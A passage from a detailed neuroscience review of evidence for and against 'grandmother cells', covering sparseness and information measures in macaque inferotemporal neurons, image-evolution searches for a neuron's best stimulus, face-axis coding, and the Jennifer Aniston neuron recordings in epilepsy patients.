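The 14 neurons had a mean *a* of 0.65. Subtracting each neuron's baseline lowered the mean to 0.33 for the whole set, but for the faces alone it was still 0.60. Rolls and Tovee compare this to an on-off neuron that is active for 60% of the faces. The comparison is a simplification, because subtracting the baseline doesn't remove weak responses above it. A neuron that rose by 50 spikes per second for one face and by 10 for each of the other 22 would score 0.67. The individual response profiles are stronger evidence against grandmother cells, because they show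 intermediate responses to several faces rather than a strong response to one face and uniformly weak responses to the rest.

The study also measured information in bits. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. On average, the neurons supplied 0.39 bits about which of 20 faces was shown, but only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other pictures was shown. A perfect grandmother cell for one of the 20 faces would supply all 4.3 bits when that face appeared but only 0.07 bits when any other face did, an average of about 0.29. The broadly tuned neurons were therefore more informative about faces, on average, than a perfect grandmother cell. This is a good argument for why a brain might use them to tell faces apart, but it doesn't rule out grandmother cells.

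Rolls and Tovee expected sparser codes in regions that store memories. In their theory, the number of patterns that a network can store and retrieve is roughly

p = kC ÷ (a ln(1/a))

where *C* is the number of modifiable connections onto each neuron and *k* is about 0.2 to 0.3. With 10,000 connections and *k* at 0.25, a network with *a* at 0.33 could store about 6,800 patterns, and one with *a* at 0.02 about 32,000. They cite values of 0.01 to 0.04 for the hippocampus. Rolls later reported a much higher figure, 0.34, for macaque hippocampal neurons that respond to where the monkey is looking, and he stresses that such values depend strongly on the stimulus set. Broad tuning in the inferotemporal cortex is thus weak evidence about neurons in the human medial temporal lobe.

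### The neurons that responded to nothing

The averages above include only neurons that responded to at least one picture. Rolls says at least ten times as many inferotemporal neurons responded to none of the 68 pictures. He concedes that some of these unresponsive neurons "might respond to just one stimulus if it could ever be found".

He doubts that they do, partly because cortical neurons usually fire now and then without a stimulus, so an experimenter can detect them and try a wide range of objects. He has also never found a neuron nearly that selective in any of his studies. Such a neuron would score about 0.015 on a test with 68 pictures, well outside the continuous range of values he observed.

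Failing to find a grandmother cell is stronger evidence against them when more neurons and pictures are tested. Suppose there were ten unresponsive neurons for each of the 14, or 140 in total, and each was a grandmother cell for one of 10,000 things. The chance that none of them would respond to any of 68 randomly chosen pictures is about 38%, so this study alone is very weak evidence that they are not grandmother cells. If Rolls's studies together included 1,000 unresponsive neurons, each tested with 68 random pictures, the chance that none would respond would fall to about 0.1%. That would be strong evidence that most of them are not grandmother cells for the kinds of things he showed, though a small minority still could be.

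### Would more pictures bring stronger responses?

Testing every picture is impossible, but a neuron's responses to a few hundred may indicate whether some untested picture is likely to drive it much more strongly. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) tried this with 674 neurons from two macaques in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*. They kept every neuron they could isolate for the whole test, whatever it responded to, which avoids the selection in Rolls and Tovee's sample.

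Each neuron's test included the same 806 photographs of faces, bodies, animals, plants and manufactured objects on a grey background. A new picture appeared every 105 milliseconds while the monkey kept its eyes on a spot, and each picture appeared about ten times. Showing the whole set ten times at that speed takes about 14 minutes, whereas a typical half-hour session with a patient covers about 100 pictures.

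The analysis concerns the upper tail of each neuron's responses, meaning the strongest 10%, or about 80 pictures. Lehky and colleagues fitted these with a generalised Pareto distribution, which insurers use to estimate the risk of rare and very large events such as earthquakes and floods. If *θ* is the firing rate at which the top 10% begins, the chance that a response in this group exceeds some higher rate *x* is

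(1 + k(x − θ)/σ)^(−1/k)

where *σ* sets the scale and *k*, the tail index, sets the shape. (This *k* has nothing to do with the one in the storage formula.) When *k* is positive, very large responses are rare but never become negligible. At zero the tail falls off exponentially. When *k* is negative, the tail stops completely at *θ* − *σ*/*k*, and no picture drawn from the same distribution can produce a stronger response.

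The next table gives the firing rate that a neuron would exceed about once in a set of each size, with *θ* at 20 spikes per second and *σ* at 10. These two values are invented, but the tail index, −0.43, is the average that Lehky and colleagues found for single neurons.

| Tail index k | 100 pictures | 806 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| 0 | 43 | 64 | 89 |
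| 0.24 | 51 | 98 | 197 |

With an index of −0.43, increasing the set from 806 pictures to 10,000 raises the expected strongest response by only about 6%. So for the typical neuron in this sample, the strongest response to the 806 pictures was probably close to the strongest that any picture of this kind could produce.

Lehky and colleagues infer that each neuron's critical feature, the part of an image that drives it, is fairly simple. If a neuron needed a rare combination of details, such as one individual's eyes, nose and hairline in the right arrangement, most pictures would have little effect, a few would match partly, and an exact match would produce a response far above the others. The distribution of responses would have a long tail, and larger picture sets would keep producing stronger responses. If the neuron needs only a dark round shape above a pale one, many objects nearly match,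 so its strongest responses cluster just below an upper limit, the pattern described by a negative *k*.

On average, a neuron's second-best picture produced 89% of the response to its best one. Lehky and colleagues regard this as evidence against grandmother cells. It is strong evidence that the typical neuron does not stand for one individual, but weaker evidence against cells for a category. A cell for hands should respond almost equally to two pictures of hands, so its second-best response should be high if the set contains several. To exclude category cells, one would need to know whether each neuron's best pictures belong to the same category.

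Averages may also hide exceptions. A small fraction of the neurons had a positive tail index, so their best responses might well have grown with a larger set of pictures. Lehky and colleagues allow that grandmother cells could exist for a few objects that an animal has seen very often and that matter greatly to its behaviour. The monkeys had seen these photographs repeatedly over months, but they had no need to recognise them.

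A more basic limitation is that the method extrapolates from the pictures in the set to others like them. A neuron might respond modestly to a common shape and very strongly to one unrelated object. If one picture in 10,000 shows that object, a random set of 806 will leave it out about 92% of the time, and the neuron's responses to the other pictures will not reveal the strong one. The tail index can show that more pictures of the same kind would probably add little, but it cannot rule out an isolated peak in the neuron's response to something different.

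This method misses cells that are silent during the search, because the experimenter has to see a neuron's spikes to isolate it as the electrode moves through the tissue. Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed any cell that had no spontaneous activity and responded to none of the pictures shown during the search. They expect such cells to be few, because the distribution of selectivity across the recorded neurons had a single peak, with no second rise at the highly selective end.

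That argument depends on how many silent cells the search would have found. Suppose the region contained as many silent grandmother cells as ordinary neurons, and the monkey saw 100 different pictures, out of 10,000 possible things, while the electrode was near each cell. Only 1% of the silent cells would have fired. The recordings would then include about seven grandmother cells alongside 674 ordinary neurons, and seven could easily be too few to produce a visible second rise. Gross and colleagues could hardly have encountered a neuron that never fires, so their report that every neuron they encountered was spontaneously active is little evidence against silent cells.

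### When the same neurons are active for every picture

Researchers also measure how concentrated the response to one picture is across the population. Lehky and colleagues used kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows when a few values lie far from the rest. The median kurtosis was 9.6 for responses to a single picture across neurons and 1.9 for responses of a single neuron across pictures. But Rolls, using his own measure, reports that the sparseness of single neurons matches that of populations. Lehky and colleagues suggest that the earlier study behind this claim, with only 44 neurons and 20 pictures, was too small to detect a difference.

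When Lehky and colleagues removed the most selective tenth of the neurons from the analysis, sparseness across neurons (population sparseness) hardly changed. It fell sharply when they removed the tenth whose firing rates varied over the widest range. A high value therefore doesn't necessarily show that each picture activates its own small group of highly selective cells. Thomas and French describe a related result, in which leaving monkey neurons specific to one category out of the analysis had no effect on how well the remaining neurons could categorise pictures.

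*Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) explains how a population can look sparse without representing different pictures with different neurons. For example, in a population of 100 neurons, 99 might fire at 5 spikes per second and one at 100. An observer could tell which picture was present if a different neuron fired at 100 for each picture, but not if the same neuron did so for every picture. The distribution of firing rates is identical in both cases, so any measure based on that distribution gives the same sparseness.

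To tell these cases apart, they calculate the correlation between all the neurons' responses to one picture and their responses to another. Pseudosparseness is the average correlation over all pairs of pictures. It is close to 0 when each picture activates an unrelated set of neurons and 1 when every picture produces the same pattern of responses. They calculated it for 15 data sets, counting subsets, from seven areas of macaque cortex, and every value lay between 0.59 and 0.98. For neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, tested with 110 pictures of objects, it was roughly two-thirds.

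With correlations this high, a response concentrated in a few neurons is poor evidence for a sparse code, because the same neurons may be just as active for the next picture. Earlier claims of sparse coding that rest only on the distribution of firing rates therefore need to be re-examined. The finding concerns populations, however, and does not affect measurements of single-neuron selectivity, such as those of Rolls and Tovee.

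High pseudosparseness doesn't exclude a localist code either. Suppose the baselines of 100 neurons vary with a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second, and each picture adds 30 spikes per second to just one neuron, a different one for each picture. This code is fully localist, yet its pseudosparseness is about 0.92 because differences in baseline dominate the correlation. Variation in baseline was also a key cause of high pseudosparseness in the simulations by Lehky and colleagues, where removing it lowered pseudosparseness from 0.74 to about a third.

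Pseudosparseness fell further, to about 0.1, when the simulated stimuli covered more of the range to which the neurons were tuned. With a narrow set, some neurons are never driven well and so appear consistently quiet. This may partly explain the highest value in the real data, 0.98, which came from an area of parietal cortex tested with only eight simple shapes. It probably doesn't explain all the high values, because in primary visual cortex hundreds of natural images gave almost the same result as hundreds of striped patterns.

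### Tens of thousands of pictures

Picture sets have since grown more than tenfold. For *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax of the ventral stream*, Paolo Papale and colleagues (2025) recorded from V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques while showing them more than 20,000 photographs. If the photographs were a random sample of everything a monkey could recognise, and a neuron responded to only one of them, the 3/*n* limit would fall to about 0.015%, or between one and two items in 10,000. That is almost low enough to identify a grandmother cell.

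The actual limit is much looser, because the photographs show 1,854 kinds of object, with about a dozen examples of each, and a second photograph of a teapot does little to show what else a teapot cell responds to. Counting kinds of object instead of photographs raises the limit to about 0.16%, or 16 items out of 10,000. Most of the photographs also appeared only once, so a chance burst could be mistaken for a response, or a real response could be missed. The recordings are multi-unit, so a site with several highly selective neurons would look like one broadly tuned neuron.

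A set of this size is better suited to building a model of what drives each recording site. Papale and colleagues used an artificial neural network to visualise the tuning at their sites. If a network predicts the recorded responses well, researchers can also use it to find new images that should drive a site more strongly than any photograph in the set.

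## Experiments that search for or synthesise a neuron's best stimulus

With a fixed set of pictures, the experimenter decides what to show before the neuron responds. A search instead uses each response to choose or build the next picture, so it can find stimuli that nobody would have thought to include. For face cells, researchers have also predicted which very different faces should produce the same response.

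### Simplifying an object until the response drops

Gross's group took a step towards such a search when they tested the hand cell with paper cutouts. Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues later developed a systematic version called the reduction method. *Neuronal selectivities to complex object features in the ventral visual pathway* (Kobatake and Tanaka, 1994) reports using it in anaesthetised macaques. The experimenter first shows a neuron many objects to find the one that drives it best. A computer then removes part of that object's image, and the experimenter checks whether the neuron still fires as strongly. If it does, the experimenter simplifies the image further. The simplest feature that still produces the maximum response is called the neuron's critical feature.

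For example, a neuron might fire strongly to a photograph of an apple. The experimenter removes the stalk, then the shading, then replaces the apple with a plain red disc. If the disc drives the neuron as strongly as the apple did, but a green disc and a red square do not, the neuron responds to something round and red. It is then a poor candidate for an apple cell, because tomatoes and some rubber balls are also round and red. A tomato might still fail to drive the neuron, though, if it has a feature that suppresses the response. Responses often grew as the images became simpler, possibly because the removed parts had been suppressing them.

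Tanaka (2017) reports in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* that single inferotemporal cells responded to moderately complex features of this kind. His group then looked for categories in the joint activity of 674 cells, using 1,084 pictures of objects. Pictures from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns across the cells. Other brain areas could therefore identify a category from the whole pattern, even if no single cell represented it.

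Reduction can correct a label that is too specific, but it is a poor way to find a second, unrelated stimulus, because it starts from one object and only removes features. If the apple neuron also fires to a particular arrangement of stripes, simplifying the apple will not reveal it.

### Breeding images from a neuron's responses

There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ ways to fill a grid of 100 by 100 squares with black and white, so nobody can show a neuron every possible picture. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues searched for images that strongly activate neurons in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019). They used a generator, an artificial neural network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. The network had learned from more than a million photographs, so its images share many statistical properties with real scenes, though few look like photographs.

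Each run began with 40 random grey textures, each generated from a list of numbers. The monkey looked at a fixed spot while each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The image's score was the neuron's spike count from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, minus background firing. The ten lists with the best scores went into the next generation unchanged. An algorithm made 30 more by recombining lists that had scored well and randomly altering some of the numbers. The generator turned these lists into images, and the cycle repeated for up to 250 generations over one to three hours. A full run therefore tested about 7,500 different images.

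The method worked in primary visual cortex, where the team could check its results against separate tests with striped patterns. The evolved images contained mainly the orientations that had produced the strongest response at each site in those tests.

The team carried out 46 runs in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys, and firing to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of the runs. They also compared each site's strongest responses to an evolved image and to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 runs, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

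The exception, and the most interesting case for grandmother cells, was a site that responded best to photographs of an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day, wearing the institution's mask and gown. The images that evolved from random textures looked somewhat like this person, which suggests that experience had shaped the site's responses. But the site fired only four spikes per second more to the photographs than to the evolved images, a difference of 3.7% of its maximum rate. A site that responded only to this person should not have responded almost as well to an unrealistic image.

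These results are consistent with the estimate by Lehky and colleagues that a neuron's best response to 806 photographs is usually close to the strongest response it would give to any such photograph. Evolved images can combine shapes and colours in ways that no photograph does, so a fixed set of photographs can give a good estimate of how a neuron responds to photographs but miss its strongest stimulus.

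Searching for a neuron's best stimulus also changes how invariant the neuron seems. Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated natural and evolved images, and found that the ranking of images by a neuron's response changed less for the natural ones. A neuron may therefore seem more tolerant of such changes when tested with images that excite it less.

### Different faces, same response

Evolved images show that a neuron can respond strongly to something unexpected. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, went further and constructed different faces that should all make a cell respond equally strongly. They recorded from face patches, regions of the macaque temporal lobe where many cells respond more to faces than to other things. They described each face as a point in a 50-dimensional space, whose coordinates specify the face's shape and appearance.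 Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reports that they showed 2,000 such faces to two macaques and recorded from 205 neurons.

They found that a simple equation describes a face cell's firing rate *r*:

r = c·f + c₀

Here **f** is the list of 50 numbers for the face, **c** is the list of the cell's 50 weights, and *c*₀ is a constant. The product **c**·**f** is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define one direction through face space, the cell's axis, and the cell's firing depends only on how far along that axis a face lies.

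The table shows a made-up cell with three features instead of 50. Its constant is 20 spikes per second, and its weights are 2 for eye size, 1 for nose width and 0 for lip shape. Each feature is measured from the average face.

| Face | Eye size | Nose width | Lip shape | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | −5 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 35 |

Two faces can differ in every feature but produce the same firing rate in a cell. With 50 features, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell's response. Doris Tsao, quoted in Caltech's *Cracking the Code of Facial Recognition*, calls this the cell's "49-dimensional null space".

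Chang and Tsao tested the prediction by engineering faces that looked drastically different but had the same position on a cell's axis. Single cells responded identically to them. This is much stronger evidence than finding a second effective face in a random set, because experimenters can use the model to construct a second face for any face they pick.

The result is limited because two kinds of tuning can look alike over a limited set of faces. A cell tuned to a straight axis keeps firing more as a face becomes more extreme along that axis. A grandmother cell would fire most to one person's face, and less if that face changed in any direction. But if all the tested faces lie on one side of that person's face, a grandmother cell can look like a cell tuned to an axis.

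Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found both peaked and sloping tuning curves in visual cortex. After evolving images, they changed the final image in small steps along many directions. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the significant tuning curves had a peak and 12% were slopes. When it had not, only 25% had a peak and 36% were slopes. Their images were not restricted to faces, so this does not show that Chang and Tsao's cells have peaks. Even if they do, many different faces would produce the same response partway up the peak, and only the response at the top could be specific to one face.

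### Faces that the monkeys knew

Bowers argues that Chang and Tsao's experiment is no evidence against grandmother cells, because the theory covers only familiar things and the monkeys did not know the human faces they saw. In the version he thinks worth testing, a cell responds most to one familiar category and less to similar ones, and recognition occurs when the cell's firing passes a threshold.

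In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object for a different reason. They argue that the idea of a cell for a single face is a straw man, because researchers had long thought that many cells jointly identify a face. Bowers also disputes this argument, but all three agree that Chang and Tsao did not overturn an established belief in grandmother cells.

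His point about familiarity is fair, and later recordings partly answer it. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, tested cells with 36 familiar monkey faces mixed with 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Nine of the familiar faces belonged to monkeys the subjects met daily. The subjects knew the rest from pictures and videos shown every day for at least a month. They spent less time looking at familiar faces than at new ones, which confirms that they could tell the two groups apart.

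Familiarity changed how cells encoded faces. In two of the three face patches the team studied, cells at first responded to familiar and unfamiliar faces along similar axes. The axes then diverged, beginning in patch AM about 105 milliseconds after a face appeared and somewhat later in the other patch. The familiar faces that evoked the strongest responses often lay near the middle of the axis for unfamiliar faces, so simply raising or lowering a cell's responses cannot explain the change. Chang and Tsao's equation, which was fitted to responses to unfamiliar faces, would therefore mispredict responses to familiar ones.

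But the cells did not become grandmother cells for the familiar faces. A separate axis fitted to the 36 familiar faces explained the cells' responses to them about as well as an axis fitted to 36 unfamiliar faces explained responses to unfamiliar faces. If every AM cell represented just one of 1,000 things that a monkey knows, only about 4% of cells should respond to at least one of the 36 faces. Yet 93% of AM cells were face-selective in an earlier test that used only a few dozen faces. This is strong evidence that most AM cells are not grandmother cells. A small minority could still have gone unnoticed, because a fitted axis shows a cell's overall trend and can miss a single exceptional response.

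She and colleagues also found that the other pictures in a set can change which ones seem effective. When familiar items outnumbered unfamiliar ones by about two to one, the average response to familiar faces was weaker than to unfamiliar faces. When only 36 of 1,036 faces were familiar, it was stronger, even for exactly the same images. With a fixed response threshold, a familiar face could therefore count as an effective stimulus in one session and not in another. (In people, Cao (2025) contrasts feature-based codes with the highly selective identity neurons that researchers have reported in the amygdala and hippocampus.)

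### Predicting responses to pictures nobody has shown

A model of a neuron lets a computer search far more pictures than a monkey could see. Ponce and colleagues used an artificial network trained to recognise objects to rank photographs by their similarity to a neuron's evolved image, searching one collection of about 60,000 photographs and another of 100,300. They then showed three monkeys the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar, all in the same session.

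As predicted, evolved images produced the strongest responses, followed by the closest photographs, with the middle and least similar groups lowest. Responses typically fell by about 6 to 21 spikes per second from one group to the next, depending on the monkey. This supports using similarity to predict a neuron's average responses, but ten photographs are too few to rule out a strong response to one of the tens of thousands of photographs that the computer ranked as poor matches.

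Stimulus searches can also be tested on artificial networks, where a computer can calculate a unit's response to every picture in a collection. Ponce and colleagues did this with more than 1.4 million photographs, and most units responded more strongly to an evolved image than to any of the photographs. Even the best of a million photographs may therefore not be a unit's best stimulus. In real neurons, evolved images could evoke stronger responses than even images optimised on network models of those neurons, so the models did not fully capture what drives the cells.

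Wang and Ponce tested a more general prediction from artificial networks. They compared the generator from the 2019 experiments, which makes texture-like images, with one that makes realistic pictures of objects. Units at every depth of the artificial networks responded more strongly to optimised textures than to optimised objects. Neurons in V1 and V4 did too, as predicted, but in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the area of the three most relevant to recognising objects, the two kinds of image evoked about equally strong responses.

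Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of extrapolation in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. They recorded face cells while macaques saw 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, and fitted one axis to each cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects. Neither axis explained any of the variation in responses to the other category. If a cell used the same axis for all images, each fit should have predicted the responses to both. In one cell the two axes pointed in opposite directions.

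When Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on artificial units built with a single axis, the face and object axes matched, so the change in picture type alone does not explain the failure. In the real cells, the two axes were similar between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. The face axis then reversed along the main dimensions of the image space in 62% of cells in one patch and 57% in another, so averaging spikes over the whole response blends two codes. The reversal did not occur for objects.

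Even with a switch of this kind, a cell would respond identically to many different faces. If the cell uses one axis early and another later, two faces need to match only on those two axes to produce the same response throughout, so in a 50-dimensional space they can still differ in 48 independent ways. But the switch does undermine the idea that a model fitted to faces can predict how a cell will respond to a teapot.

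### Where a search can fail

A search can find only images that its generator can make. In V1, Wang and Ponce's texture generator raised firing significantly in all ten runs, while the object generator never did in ten runs at the same sites. An experimenter with only the object generator might have concluded that these neurons had no strong stimulus. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, each generator succeeded in roughly 60% of 106 runs.

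Using both generators there also showed again that a site's best stimulus need not be unique. At one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass, yet both images produced comparable firing. Wang and Ponce think that such pairs share a small local feature, in this case a curved edge like the one in the bird's neck. That seems plausible, but the recording at this site was multi-unit, so the images could in principle have driven different neurons.

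A search that climbs towards images that raise firing can also stop at a local peak, a good image when a better one lies elsewhere. Restarting from new textures helps, but can take many runs. If each run has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a second peak, three independent runs will all miss it about 86% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it, or at least 59 hours if each run lasts an hour or more. The rule of three applies here too, with runs in place of pictures. Ponce and colleagues doubt that a neuron must have a single best stimulus.

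The search also requires graded responses. If some of the first 40 textures produce 3, 5 or 9 extra spikes, the algorithm can build on the best ones. If none produces any, every image has the same score and the algorithm chooses the next generation at random. Wang and Ponce's results suggest that the search gets harder at later stages of the visual pathway. Texture searches took about 10 generations to achieve 80% of their gain in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, where they also succeeded less often.

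Medical Xpress' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons* (2019) reports that Carlos Ponce hoped the method would extend to neurons in the hippocampus. A cell there that is nearly silent and responds to a particular person would be a difficult target. Random textures do not gradually come to resemble someone the patient knows, and the cell may not fire until the patient recognises the person. Starting from a photograph that already drives the cell would solve this problem, and the search could then show whether the hair or the smile matters. But the search would be unlikely to reach the person's written name, because an image halfway between a face and a line of text is not recognisable as either.

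## Recordings from patients: the Jennifer Aniston study and its direct follow-ups

Patients, unlike monkeys, can read names, so recordings from them can test whether a neuron responds to a person however that person is presented. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known test of this kind, which involved eight epilepsy patients and identified the Jennifer Aniston neuron. The patients had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for 7 to 10 days, at sites that surgeons chose on clinical grounds alone.

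In earlier recordings, the team had found one unit that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and others that responded only to the Beatles, to cartoons from *The Simpsons* or to the basketball player Michael Jordan. These were chance finds, so the team designed the new experiment to search for such units systematically.

### A morning session and a follow-up

The search began with a screening session, usually early in the morning. Patients saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the team had chosen after interviewing the patients. Each picture appeared six times in random order, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a human face. The team then worked out which pictures at least one unit had responded to, which took three to five hours according to *Visual Representations in the Human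 MTL*, a co-author's thesis chapter on the same data.

A testing session followed, with three to eight views of each person or object whose picture had driven a unit. If too few pictures had done so, the team added those that had come closest. The session contained 89 pictures on average, covering about 14 individuals or objects, along with single pictures of unrelated things. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, patients also saw written names. For example, if one photograph of Halle Berry had driven a unit in the morning, the later set would contain several very different photographs of her and usually her name.

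The 21 testing sessions yielded 993 units, 343 of them single units and 650 multi-units. For each unit and picture, Quian Quiroga and colleagues took the median number of spikes over the six showings, counting from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They counted the unit as responding if this median exceeded the baseline mean by five standard deviations and was at least two spikes. Using the median prevents a burst in a single showing from counting as a response. The two-spike minimum matters for nearly silent cells such as the Aniston unit, for which five standard deviations above baseline came to only 0.82 spikes.

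By this rule, 132 units responded to at least one picture. On average they responded to 2.8% of the pictures, or two to three out of 89, though the least selective unit responded to 22.8%. The set had about six views of each of 14 items, so a unit that responded to every view of one item would respond to about 7% of the pictures. The average is lower than that, so many of the 132 units must have responded to only some views of an item.

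### Measuring invariance

For each responsive unit, the team asked whether the pictures of one individual produced more spikes than the other pictures. They used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool for judging how well a signal separates two groups. The analysis starts with a spike-count threshold that no picture reaches, then lowers it. At each step it plots the fraction of the individual's pictures that pass against the fraction of other pictures that do. The area under the curve is 1 if every picture of the individual passes before any other picture, and about 0.5 if the pictures pass in random order.

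The area is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the individual produced more spikes than one chosen randomly from the other pictures, with ties counted as half. To check that a high value was not luck, the team repeated the calculation for 99 random sets with the same number of pictures. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than the areas for all 99 random sets.

Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 were selective for individuals, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods. The test is slightly too easy, because the team tested each unit on an individual who had already made it respond, but did not choose the random sets this way. This probably raises the chance of passing by luck from 1% to about 3–5%, which would account for four to seven of the 51 units.

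A unit can have a high area for Aniston and still respond strongly to someone else. Suppose a set contains seven pictures of Aniston and 80 others, four of which show another actress. A unit that fired more to each of those four pictures than to any picture of Aniston could still have an area of 0.95 for Aniston, slightly above the median in the study.

Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. These were 2 of the 30 single units and 6 of the 21 multi-units. One would expect this difference if some of the double responses came from two neurons that the software had merged.

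### Three units

| | Jennifer Aniston | Halle Berry | Sydney Opera House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Left posterior hippocampus | Right anterior hippocampus | Left anterior hippocampus |
| Type | Single unit | Single unit | Multi-unit |
| Effective stimuli | Seven photographs of her alone | Photographs, some in costume; a drawing; her written name | Photographs of two buildings; the words "Sydney Opera" |
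| Average baseline spikes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.64 |
| ROC area | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The patient with the Aniston unit saw 87 pictures. The unit fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of Aniston alone appeared, and it was almost silent for nearly everything else. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The analysis did not count those as pictures of Aniston, and if it had, the area under the ROC curve would have been below 1. *Visual Representations in the Human MTL* adds that a unit on the other side of the same patient's brain responded only to pictures of the couple. Nobody had predicted this division before seeing the responses, so they don't establish that one unit represented Aniston and the other her marriage.

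The Halle Berry unit is better evidence that a cell can respond to a person rather than to a visual feature. Quian Quiroga reports that it responded to four ordinary pictures of her, three of her in costume as Catwoman, a caricature and her written name. It did not respond to other images of Catwoman. Berry's face was not visible in the costume, so the response probably depended on the patient knowing who was playing the part. Her written name looks nothing like her face, so a shared visual feature is a very unlikely explanation.

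The evidence that the unit responded to no other name is much weaker, because the patient saw only seven others. A cell that responded to 35% of all names would have about a 5% chance of responding to none of seven names chosen at random.

The Sydney Opera unit also responded to pictures of the Baha'i Temple in New Delhi. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so this apparent failure of selectivity matched what the patient believed. Since this was a multi-unit, the photographs and the name might have driven different neurons. That would be a coincidence, because Rey and colleagues report that neurons recorded on the same wire typically respond to unrelated things.

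Responses to names were uncommon. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both an individual and that individual's name but to no other name.

### What the two sessions establish

The testing session tests invariance well. A cell that responded to only 65% of pictures of Aniston alone would respond to all seven in a random set 5% of the time. The team also chose pictures that differed as much as possible in clothing, size and viewpoint, so seven responses out of seven are stronger evidence than they would be with random photographs.

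The same session provides much less evidence about exclusiveness. The 80 pictures that did not drive the Aniston unit tested fewer than 80 alternatives, because several views of the Eiffel Tower test only one. If that session was typical, its repeated items covered about 13 alternatives to Aniston. If 13 alternatives chosen at random all produced no response, the unit could still respond to up to about 21% of everything the patient could recognise (the 95% limit). For the 93 other pictures in an average screening session, the limit would be about 3%. Single pictures of unrelated things would tighten the 21% limit somewhat.

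Most of those 13 alternatives had already appeared in the morning, so testing them again adds few new individuals, but it reduces the risk that a chance dip in firing hid a real response. Combining the data from both sessions would give a tighter limit than the testing session alone, but only if the electrode was still recording the same neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that recording conditions can change within a few hours, so they tried to keep the gap short. Nearly all their published results come from the testing sessions.

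The screening sessions are more informative about exclusiveness, and responses in them appear less exclusive than in the famous examples. About three of 94 pictures (3.1%) drove a response. If this is an average per responsive unit, like the figure for the testing sessions, and most pictures showed different things, the average responsive unit responded to about three different things before the follow-up began. A few broadly responsive units could have raised that average, so the typical number may be lower.

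The screening procedure may also have missed some of the most selective cells. To save time, the team looked at all the spikes on each wire together and sorted them into units only later. In a 16-minute recording from another patient, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on one wire. A single unit that produced only 1% of them responded selectively to the Taj Mahal, but the response was invisible until the spikes were sorted. In screening with unsorted spikes, the Taj Mahal would have looked ineffective on that wire and might have been left out of the later set.

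### Why the team did not claim grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga and colleagues said they did not mean to show single neurons "coding uniquely for discrete percepts". Some of their units responded to more than one individual or object. Their sessions were so short that they could test only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. And they had so little trouble finding pictures that made the cells fire that they thought each cell might represent more than one class of images.

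According to the argument from ease, the discovery of the Aniston unit is itself evidence that the unit is not a grandmother cell. If every recorded neuron represented one of 10,000 things, a screening set of 94 random pictures would include a given neuron's item less than 1% of the time, so about nine of 993 single neurons should respond. The team found 132 responsive units. Some multi-units contain several neurons, which raises the expected number, but it would still be far below 132 unless they contained dozens each.

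A defender of grandmother cells could reply that the pictures were not random. If most of these neurons represent the few hundred things that matter most to a patient at the time, a set of pictures based on an interview would include many of those things. If there were about 700 of them, 94 pictures could drive 13% of the neurons. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many things these cells represent, a problem Waydo and colleagues later tried to address statistically.

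### Lisa Kudrow, spoken names and new acquaintances

The next-day response to Lisa Kudrow suggests that the original test of the Aniston unit missed a stimulus that the neuron responds to, although the recordings from the two days may not have come from the same neuron. If the unit that responded to Kudrow also responded to Aniston on the second day, it was probably the same neuron, because neurons near one wire seldom respond to related things.

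Rey and colleagues describe such double responses as "not uncommon". Besides the unit for Luke Skywalker and Yoda, they mention one that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower.

A later study from the same group, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), added sound to the test of invariance. Patients saw three pictures of each person, read the person's name and heard a synthesised voice say it. Roy quotes two of the results. A unit in the hippocampus fired to all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A unit in the entorhinal cortex fired to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, with no other significant response.

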